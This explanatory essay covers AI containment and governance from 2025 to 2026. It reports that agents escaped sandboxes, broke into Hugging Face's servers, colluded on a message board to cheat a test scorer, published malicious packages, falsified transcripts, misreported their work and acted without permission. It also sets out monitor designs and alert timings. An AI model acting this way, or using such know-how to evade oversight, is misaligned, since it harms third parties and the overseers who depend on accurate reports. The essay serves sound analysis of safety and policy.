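The latest results are less encouraging about how long the effects of filtering last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins rather than on text. Leaving out viral proteins made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations would affect such proteins, and hardly changed their performance on others. But when the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, even the largest recovered the lost ability for about $80 of computing time. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already reported a similar weakness in Evo 2, a filtered model of DNA. Researchers could extract useful predictions about viruses from the model's internal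 workings without retraining it.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the text to be the main obstacle. They point out that the data and questions for their biology test came from a set that cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Data on viral proteins is much easier to collect, because public databases contain the sequences. Filtering therefore protects best against an amateur who has downloaded a model but lacks the right papers and the skill to retrain it. An expert may be able to undo the filtering, but probably needs the model's help less.

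Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI companies filter their training data. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, partly because of competition and copyright.

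### Missing facts and unchanged motives

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues asked models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and let them read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well. A filtered model with a search tool might look up information its developer left out of the training data. The researchers point out that a person with the same tool could read the paper without the model, but a novice may need someone to explain it.

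The researchers tried adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts until the researchers also fine-tuned the models. No defence they tested withstood both attacks together. Kyle O'Brien has since written in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not keep working as models improve, and he worries that companies regard it as a robust solution.

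Removing knowledge from the training data also does little to change a model's motives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. A model can also acquire tendencies after pretraining. If reinforcement learning rewards it for cheating on a programming test, it may learn to cheat regardless of what its pretraining data contained.

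Training data about AI may still affect how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models gave fewer misaligned answers when researchers removed discussion of AI from their training data. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems had a much larger effect, cutting misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 9%. On this evidence, a developer worried about a model's motives should probably spend more effort adding good examples than deleting bad ones. But the test measured answers to questions, which may not match how a model acts.

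Another drawback of filtering is that it withholds the same knowledge from every user. A vaccine laboratory that needs virology would require a separate model, and training a large model twice is prohibitively expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible solution in which only a separate group of artificial neurons learns from virology texts during training. The developer can delete that group for the public and keep it for a vetted laboratory. With four such groups, a single training run can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

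In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and warns that some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate from general knowledge. Skill at breaking into software is a likely example, because it depends heavily on understanding software.

### Why an unreleased model is not contained

When a developer can't remove a dangerous ability from a model, it can keep the whole model inside the company. Outsiders then have no access to it, and staff can test it without worrying about a public launch. Even so, the model may not be fully contained.

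METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disputed this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). It notes that crash tests and drug trials take place before sale because those products mainly endanger their buyers. A powerful AI model can endanger other people as soon as it exists. METR therefore compares it to a dangerous pathogen, which a laboratory must handle safely long before it considers selling anything.

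The simplest danger with an unreleased model is that someone steals its weights. A company can stop using a model within minutes, but it has to guard the weights for as long as it keeps them. A thief gets roughly what an open release would have provided, while honest researchers and hospitals get no access. Safety tests just before launch do little to prevent theft, and they don't stop an employee from misusing the model in the months before the tests.

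The danger from a misaligned model depends on what staff let it do, and they often give an internal model credentials for the company's computers and other access that a public chatbot doesn't have. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, examined this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. One of its main concerns is that a misaligned model doing AI research might alter the data or tests for its successor so that the successor shared its aims. Staff who relied on the model to check the work might not notice.

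Internal use can also be extensive. If 2,000 engineers each give a model 20 tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in a million tasks will occur about every 25 days, on machines that hold the company's most valuable code.

A company that keeps a model private knows who its users are, can record everything the model does, and can withdraw the model's permissions at once. These controls should prevent a lot of misuse, but they help against a misaligned model only if the company examines the records and can recognise a harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, with better monitoring and security while the model is in use. The dangers of internal use looked less theoretical by July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

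Secrecy also leaves people outside the company unprepared. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce a realistic photograph of any scene. People who know it exists can be suspicious of surprising photographs, but if it is secret, the few people with access could deceive everyone else. Apollo has a similar worry about power, since a company whose models did most of its research could move far ahead of competitors and governments without their knowing.

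Secrecy protects a model a little, because thieves are less likely to look for something they don't know about. METR accepts this and doesn't ask companies to publish everything about their models. It wants them to disclose dangerous abilities responsibly, explain their rules for developing and using such models, and let independent experts examine those rules.

### Thresholds and laws for internal use

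Some company rules already covered part of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm. A model reaches the *High* threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger.

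| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
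| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

OpenAI, the main advocate of iterative deployment, wrote an exception to it into its own rules. It tracks an ability only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Learning from mistakes works worst for these dangers. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new ones may require safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

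Under the framework, OpenAI must protect a High model from theft during development and add adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so the framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it does.

The framework's rules for internal use below the Critical threshold are uneven. A model with High ability in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to break out of a sandbox or disable the company's monitoring. For a model with High ability in self-improvement, the one most likely to be doing research throughout the company, the framework's table of safeguards lists only protection against theft. Elsewhere, in its response to systems that can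 carry out long tasks without direction, the framework proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for High models.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to internal misalignment but calls the new version "underspecified and totally inadequate". It mainly objects that the framework seldom states how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI's leaders also make the final decision, after hearing from an internal advisory group. They may relax the requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor, and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. This rule is sensible if the extra harm really would be small, but it leaves that judgment to OpenAI, which has a competitive reason to relax the requirements.

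The halt requirement became a practical question in August 2026, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

By then, California law also covered internal use. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Developers must also send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. They do not need the state's approval before using a model.

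Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties mainly apply once a company puts a model on the European market. Those duties may therefore not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

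OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies both sets of rules. The risk assessments it describes cover OpenAI's released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight. The framework also commits OpenAI to protecting unreleased weights with encryption, monitoring and limits on access. The risk assessments would not obviously cover an employee's use of an internal model to plan an attack.

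OpenAI's three-level scale for loss of control shows how hard this risk is to assess. At the middle level, a model can reliably avoid detection by a variety of evaluation methods. A developer can test for this ability by instructing a model to hide something, but if the test finds nothing, the model might lack the ability or might have used it to avoid detection. OpenAI says that most of the scale is exploratory.

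Kwon and Casper found another gap in the American and European rules of 2025, which rely on assessments at particular moments even though an internal model may change continually. A company might assess a model on Monday and give it access to a new set of computers on Wednesday, and the assessment would not cover the new access.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would give only to selected organisations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not test it against their own defences first. The limited release, called Project Glasswing, was designed to give defenders a head start.

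Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and its skill at finding security flaws came with large improvements in other areas. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* reports that it scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. On a standard test of repairing software, the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%. Gains this large weaken the argument that each release is only a small step beyond the last. They also suggest that filtering the training data would have been a poor alternative, because repairing complicated programs probably takes most of the knowledge needed to find their weaknesses.

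The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and NVIDIA. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, according to mythos.one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that Anthropic and AWS prioritised businesses essential to the internet and maintainers of widely used open-source software. One repair by such an organisation can protect hundreds of millions of people who will never use the model.

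By the day of the announcement, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction was justified because other models would soon have similar abilities. His reasoning fits the economic argument for giving defenders access first, which depends on repairs taking longer than attacks. But the number of flaws found is a poor measure of what defenders gained, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone has written a repair and users have installed it. A long list of flaws may also overwhelm the volunteers who maintain a small project.

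One objection is that Anthropic chose who could defend themselves. A small company benefits when Microsoft or Apple fixes a program it uses, but nobody on Anthropic's list will inspect the software that the company wrote for itself. OpenAI rejects access this narrow in its cybersecurity plan. But every additional user might misuse the model or lose a password. Anthropic could vet 50 organisations fairly carefully, but probably not 50,000.

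There is less reason here than with GPT-2 in 2019 to suspect that a company withheld a model to make it look impressive. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and could test the model themselves. Software owners can also confirm security flaws found in their own code.

A better objection is that the limited release was mainly a precaution against criminals and did little about misalignment. When a model is looking for security flaws, a small misunderstanding of its instructions could lead it to enter somebody else's system.

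Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted people to be able to use models of the same class safely and widely. About nine weeks later, on 9 June 2026, it released two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts some of these safeguards for trusted partners. Most people could therefore use a very strong model without its most dangerous abilities, as long as the software that sorts requests recognised the dangerous ones, which is difficult because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

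Anthropic later opened other routes to the less restricted version. By September 2026, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* listed three groups as eligible for Mythos 5.1: approved Glasswing customers, vetted cybersecurity teams, and life-science researchers in a programme run with the US government. All of them had to belong to organisations in the United States, so a security team in Germany or India could not get the same version even if it was defending the same software.

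## Test models reach real systems and training moves offline, July to October 2026

Until 2026, most of the evidence about containing strong AI systems came from arguments, games and small experiments. In the summer of 2026, every major AI laboratory reported security incidents involving its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some of the models had entered the computers of companies that were not involved in testing them.

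### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work for very long periods without help, and let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the model often kept trying when it met a restriction, and sometimes got past it, whereas earlier models had stopped and reported back.

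In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only in OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past its sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not take back the leaked idea, because other contestants had already read it. The idea was harmless and even useful, and six later record-setting entries cited the post.

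OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks without seriously circumventing the safeguards.

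OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. This is a loose use of the term, because only OpenAI's staff used the model. The episode supports small, monitored trials that someone can stop, which many advocates of containment would also recommend.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, disclosed a break-in to its systems. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI's staff linked the break-in to the company's own AI agents, models that act through software tools. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and announced its involvement the next day.

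The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI tested the model without some of the safeguards used in its public products, so that it could measure the model's full ability. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but both barriers failed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

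OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

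The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within about four hours of setting up the message board, they could produce the correct answer to any task by cheating. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way, so they looked for clues about the scorer and ways to trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed. OpenAI's report emphasizes the agents' attempts to look up solutions online more, which METR also found but considered less important.

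Impossible tasks made this behaviour much more likely. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent given an impossible task can only give up or cheat, and these agents rarely gave up. OpenAI now also rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

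Some agents found the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO". The agents persuaded one another and didn't need any human to agree, whereas in the AI-box games the machine had to persuade a human gatekeeper.

METR's findings have some limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and relied on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation* objected that the activity had begun before that week and continued after it. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of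 the transcripts, though Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, describes the examples as tests that were easy to notice and says agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

The trouble had begun on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file it needed. By late May an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. Early in July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Engineers repaired the service, which also happened to erase the agents' message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The repair did not change the agents' behaviour, partly because the managers handling the outage did not know how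 significant the messages were.

OpenAI already had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. The model was therefore far more dangerous in the laboratory than it would be with the safeguards customers get. Tests of a model's full ability have to remove some of its safeguards, so they need unusually good containment.

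### Simulations that were connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. One model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The oldest model continued its attack after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion about its own target.

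The test environments had been open from the start, so the models did not escape from them. The models had also been misinformed about where they were, and the people who set up the tests were partly to blame. Anthropic at first stressed that it saw no evidence of a model trying to escape or pursuing a goal of its own. But in September, after finding a fourth case, it judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the behaviour was misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

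In August OpenAI reported a similar accident, in which Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, left OpenAI's models online during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. The exercise's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* also links the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to Irregular's tests. Tests at companies that share a contractor can fail together, so counting these incidents as three independent failures would exaggerate how often containment fails.

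On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

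In August, Axios reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's October suspension suggests that it no longer trusted those safeguards enough to let models under test use the live internet. The suspension doesn't quite contradict the company's earlier view, because it applied to evaluations and Anthropic did not stop training.

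### OpenAI's pauses and the cost of monitoring

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these steps on 18 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

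OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also had to consider Astra, the unreleased model that might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. But Hugging Face seems to have been at least the more urgent reason for the training pause, which began in late July. OpenAI did not determine that Astra might have reached that level until 7 August, though it may have had earlier signs.

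OpenAI then extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest, such as its staff's coding agents, and had left others uncovered. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is less capable than Astra, uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

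A dangerous agent could therefore operate for about an hour even if everything works as planned. An hour is a long time for software, but it is much shorter than the eight days that passed in July between the first intrusion into Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company could therefore run those models about 17% less, since 1/1.2 is 0.83. Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to OpenAI's total computing, which also includes other work, such as the calculations that update a model during training. If the monitored work were half of the total, for example, monitoring would add 10%.

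That is expensive, but probably not enough to force a company to choose between monitoring and staying competitive. SiliconANGLE suggests the new measures could eventually require OpenAI to raise prices. The delays may matter more, since OpenAI also reports high costs from rebuilding its research systems and moving work to them. A company that stops its largest training run while its rivals continue takes the competitive risk that Vinge described.

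The stronger measures failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task reached the internet without permission and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems further. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed.

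By then OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

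On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would become a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. A safety case would still require developers to give reasons for continuing a run, whereas in June OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious run continue because nobody saw a need to stop it.

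### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. Three weeks later, it said that these models now train without live internet access. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”* ("OpenAI has built a 'fake internet'", 2026) describes how this works. OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of real web pages so that a model can practise searching and browsing. The model can still run programs and operate a computer inside the sandbox. Each task's permissions determine which files and services the model may use.

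A stored web removes one reason to give a model in training an outside connection, but it does not guarantee isolation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in many of the spring training runs off the internet, and they reached it anyway. The new system also still needs a few connections to other machines, for example to record what happens and check who has access.

OpenAI therefore had its strongest models attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways out of the sandbox and onto the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. According to Huxiu, OpenAI says it has fixed the problems and increased monitoring. The models had received hints in most of the tests of communication between tasks, and some critics complained that the company had given the models all the tools they needed. Hints are sensible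 when the purpose is to find holes before a less friendly model does, but success with hints is poor evidence of how often a model would find the same holes during ordinary training.

The new arrangement makes training less realistic. A stored page can't change, answer an email or accept a payment. A model can learn from it how to read an airline's timetable, but not what to do when the last seat sells out halfway through a booking. Engineers can build working imitations of websites, like those already in research environments such as WebArena, but these include only the difficulties their builders thought of. The live web has many others, including pages designed to trick AI agents.

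A less obvious problem is that missing pages can make a task impossible. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using several linked documents, but it had no internet access and could not open them. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to get internet access by attacking an internal service.

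If each task needs ten web pages, and the stored copy has an independent 95% chance of containing each page, only about 60% of the tasks (0.95^10) will be possible. At 99% coverage, about 90% will be. A developer could remove the broken tasks or reward the model for reporting them, but it has to find them first. Otherwise, offline training, which is intended to contain misbehaviour, might train the model to look for forbidden ways around missing information.

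Offline training could also teach a model that its actions have no consequences. If it sends a rude message or deletes a customer's records on an imitation website, nobody is hurt, and the score may not change. A developer can penalise such actions only if it anticipated them and the imitation records them. The Claude models that treated real companies as part of an exercise show why such a belief would be dangerous, but not that offline training caused their behaviour.

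Finally, most useful agents will eventually have to use the live web, so offline training only postpones their first contact with it until internal use or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides its precautions by stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards against misuse and misalignment when the public does. The delay is valuable if alignment training and testing have made the model safer by then. The company must still watch the model carefully when it first goes online, because it will encounter situations that the stored copy of the web did not contain.

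### When a model suspects a test

A more realistic environment also gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness makes good test results harder to trust, and it can arise without the hostile planning behind Bostrom's treacherous turn. A model may simply have learned in training to behave especially well on certain kinds of question.

OpenAI writes that existing models' awareness of being tested has already influenced their results on alignment tests, citing work on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

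In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that it had tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The 96% figure measures how often the possibility of a test came up during tests, not in the model's ordinary work, and it doesn't show that the model was sure of it or behaved better because of it. If the model raised the same suspicion almost as often with real customers, the suspicion would be little help in judging when it was safe to misbehave. A high rate in tests and a low rate in real use would be more worrying, because the model could then tell the two apart.

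Even so, the figure leaves very little evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, the model considers the possibility of a test in 960 of them, and it misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it does. Only 40 cases can then reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing even one failure is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If all 1,000 could reveal it, a failure would be almost certain to appear. This example is pessimistic, since suspicion may have little effect on behaviour. But the model may also have noticed the test in some of the remaining 40 cases without the testers being able to tell.

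A model's awareness that it is being tested can hide its faults, but it can also produce behaviour that the model might not show with an ordinary customer. The usual account covers only the first effect, in which the model behaves too well. In the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents were aware that they were taking a test, and they reasoned at length about the scorer and attacked other companies to learn more about it. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, and some then dismissed evidence that the people they were harming were real.

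A developer would be wrong to discount bad results because the model thought it was only playing a game. A model that often suspects a test may sometimes suspect one when it is dealing with a real bank or hospital, and then treat the damage as part of the exercise.

### Whether the failures were small enough to learn from

Critics of containment had argued for decades that a capable system would find a way out of its box, and in 2026 agents found several ways out. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of METR's report wrote that what investigators observed "was already predicted long ago", though the reader had not predicted the details. One of the investigators, however, had expected something milder. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* explains that its author had thought the reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, but instead found large teams of agents with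 several ways of communicating.

Babcock and colleagues made the most accurate prediction. They imagined a buggy experiment that exploits a flaw because doing so earns more points. That is much closer to what happened than Vinge and Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a superhuman mind talks its way past its keepers. Babcock and colleagues also thought that modest barriers might stop many such accidents, so their prediction was a reason to improve containment.

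The containment used in July was not very good. OpenAI had left its monitors off and ignored early warnings, and the Claude models were online by mistake. The July incidents are therefore poor evidence about how well careful containment works. But human error is part of any real system of containment, and the September breach happened after OpenAI had spent weeks improving its defences. Supporters of containment have to explain how a company under commercial pressure will do better every day for years.

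In OpenAI's interpretation, limited use exposes faults early, when a company can still correct them. The case of its long-running model supports this fairly well, because staff knew the model was on trial, saw what it did, stopped it and improved the safeguards. The Hugging Face case supports only part of the argument. The dangerous behaviour appeared in a mild form, as a note about a missing file, 60 days before the first intrusion, so Yudkowsky's worry that the worst faults will stay hidden until late doesn't describe this fault. But OpenAI did not learn from the mild form in time, so it was perhaps right to call the later attack a "warning shot", though it could have said the same of the events of May.

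Releasing the model to the public probably would not have helped either. The agents misbehaved most on very difficult hacking tasks with safeguards missing, and few customers would have used them that way. Early release finds faults that depend on what millions of people do, whereas these resulted from the company's own use of a model the public never had. The people whose systems the agents entered had also not volunteered for any trial.

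The harm was small compared with the catastrophes that critics fear. OpenAI reported no damage to its customers' data from the Hugging Face incident, and the September breach seems to have consisted of questions to a chatbot. This was partly luck, because the agents were trying to raise their score on a test and the information they sought was on a website that shares AI models. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the barriers would have worked any better if the agents had looked for it in a hospital's computers.

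## The dispute over withholding the strongest models, September to December 2026

After the summer's break-ins, AI companies had to decide what to do with finished models that were stronger than anything on the market but less trustworthy than they wanted. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Two days later, Google announced its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, but gave it only to a small group of security specialists. By late November, people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to release such models at all and whether to keep training stronger ones.

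### Two models held back

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). It was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

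Small lapses in honesty matter more in a model that works for longer. If a model misreports one action in a thousand, the chance of at least one false report is about 18% in a task of 200 actions (1 − 0.999^200) and about 86% in a task of 2,000. Someone who hands over a whole day's work will rarely check every step, so the model's report may be all they see.

Concern about criminal misuse was not OpenAI's reason for withholding the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, and had described stronger safeguards for releasing it. A filter can block a criminal's request for help breaking into a computer system, but it does much less to stop a model from misleading an honest customer about an ordinary job, because nothing in the customer's request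 looks wrong.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, whereas Zeff wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models. Events have fitted Zeff's account better, since the next Astra model to reach the public, in November, was GPT-6.2. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and a related article listed there. Those ratings did not rule out release, because OpenAI's rules require a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review together, and a model with dangerous abilities can pass if the reviewers trust the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

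If a company drops one model and releases the next one that passes its tests, the new model may misbehave only in ways the tests miss. Anthropic's plan of repeated audits has the same problem. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He welcomed the decision, but warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the cause. He also wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His research also suggests that tests of a single agent can't always predict how a group of agents will behave.

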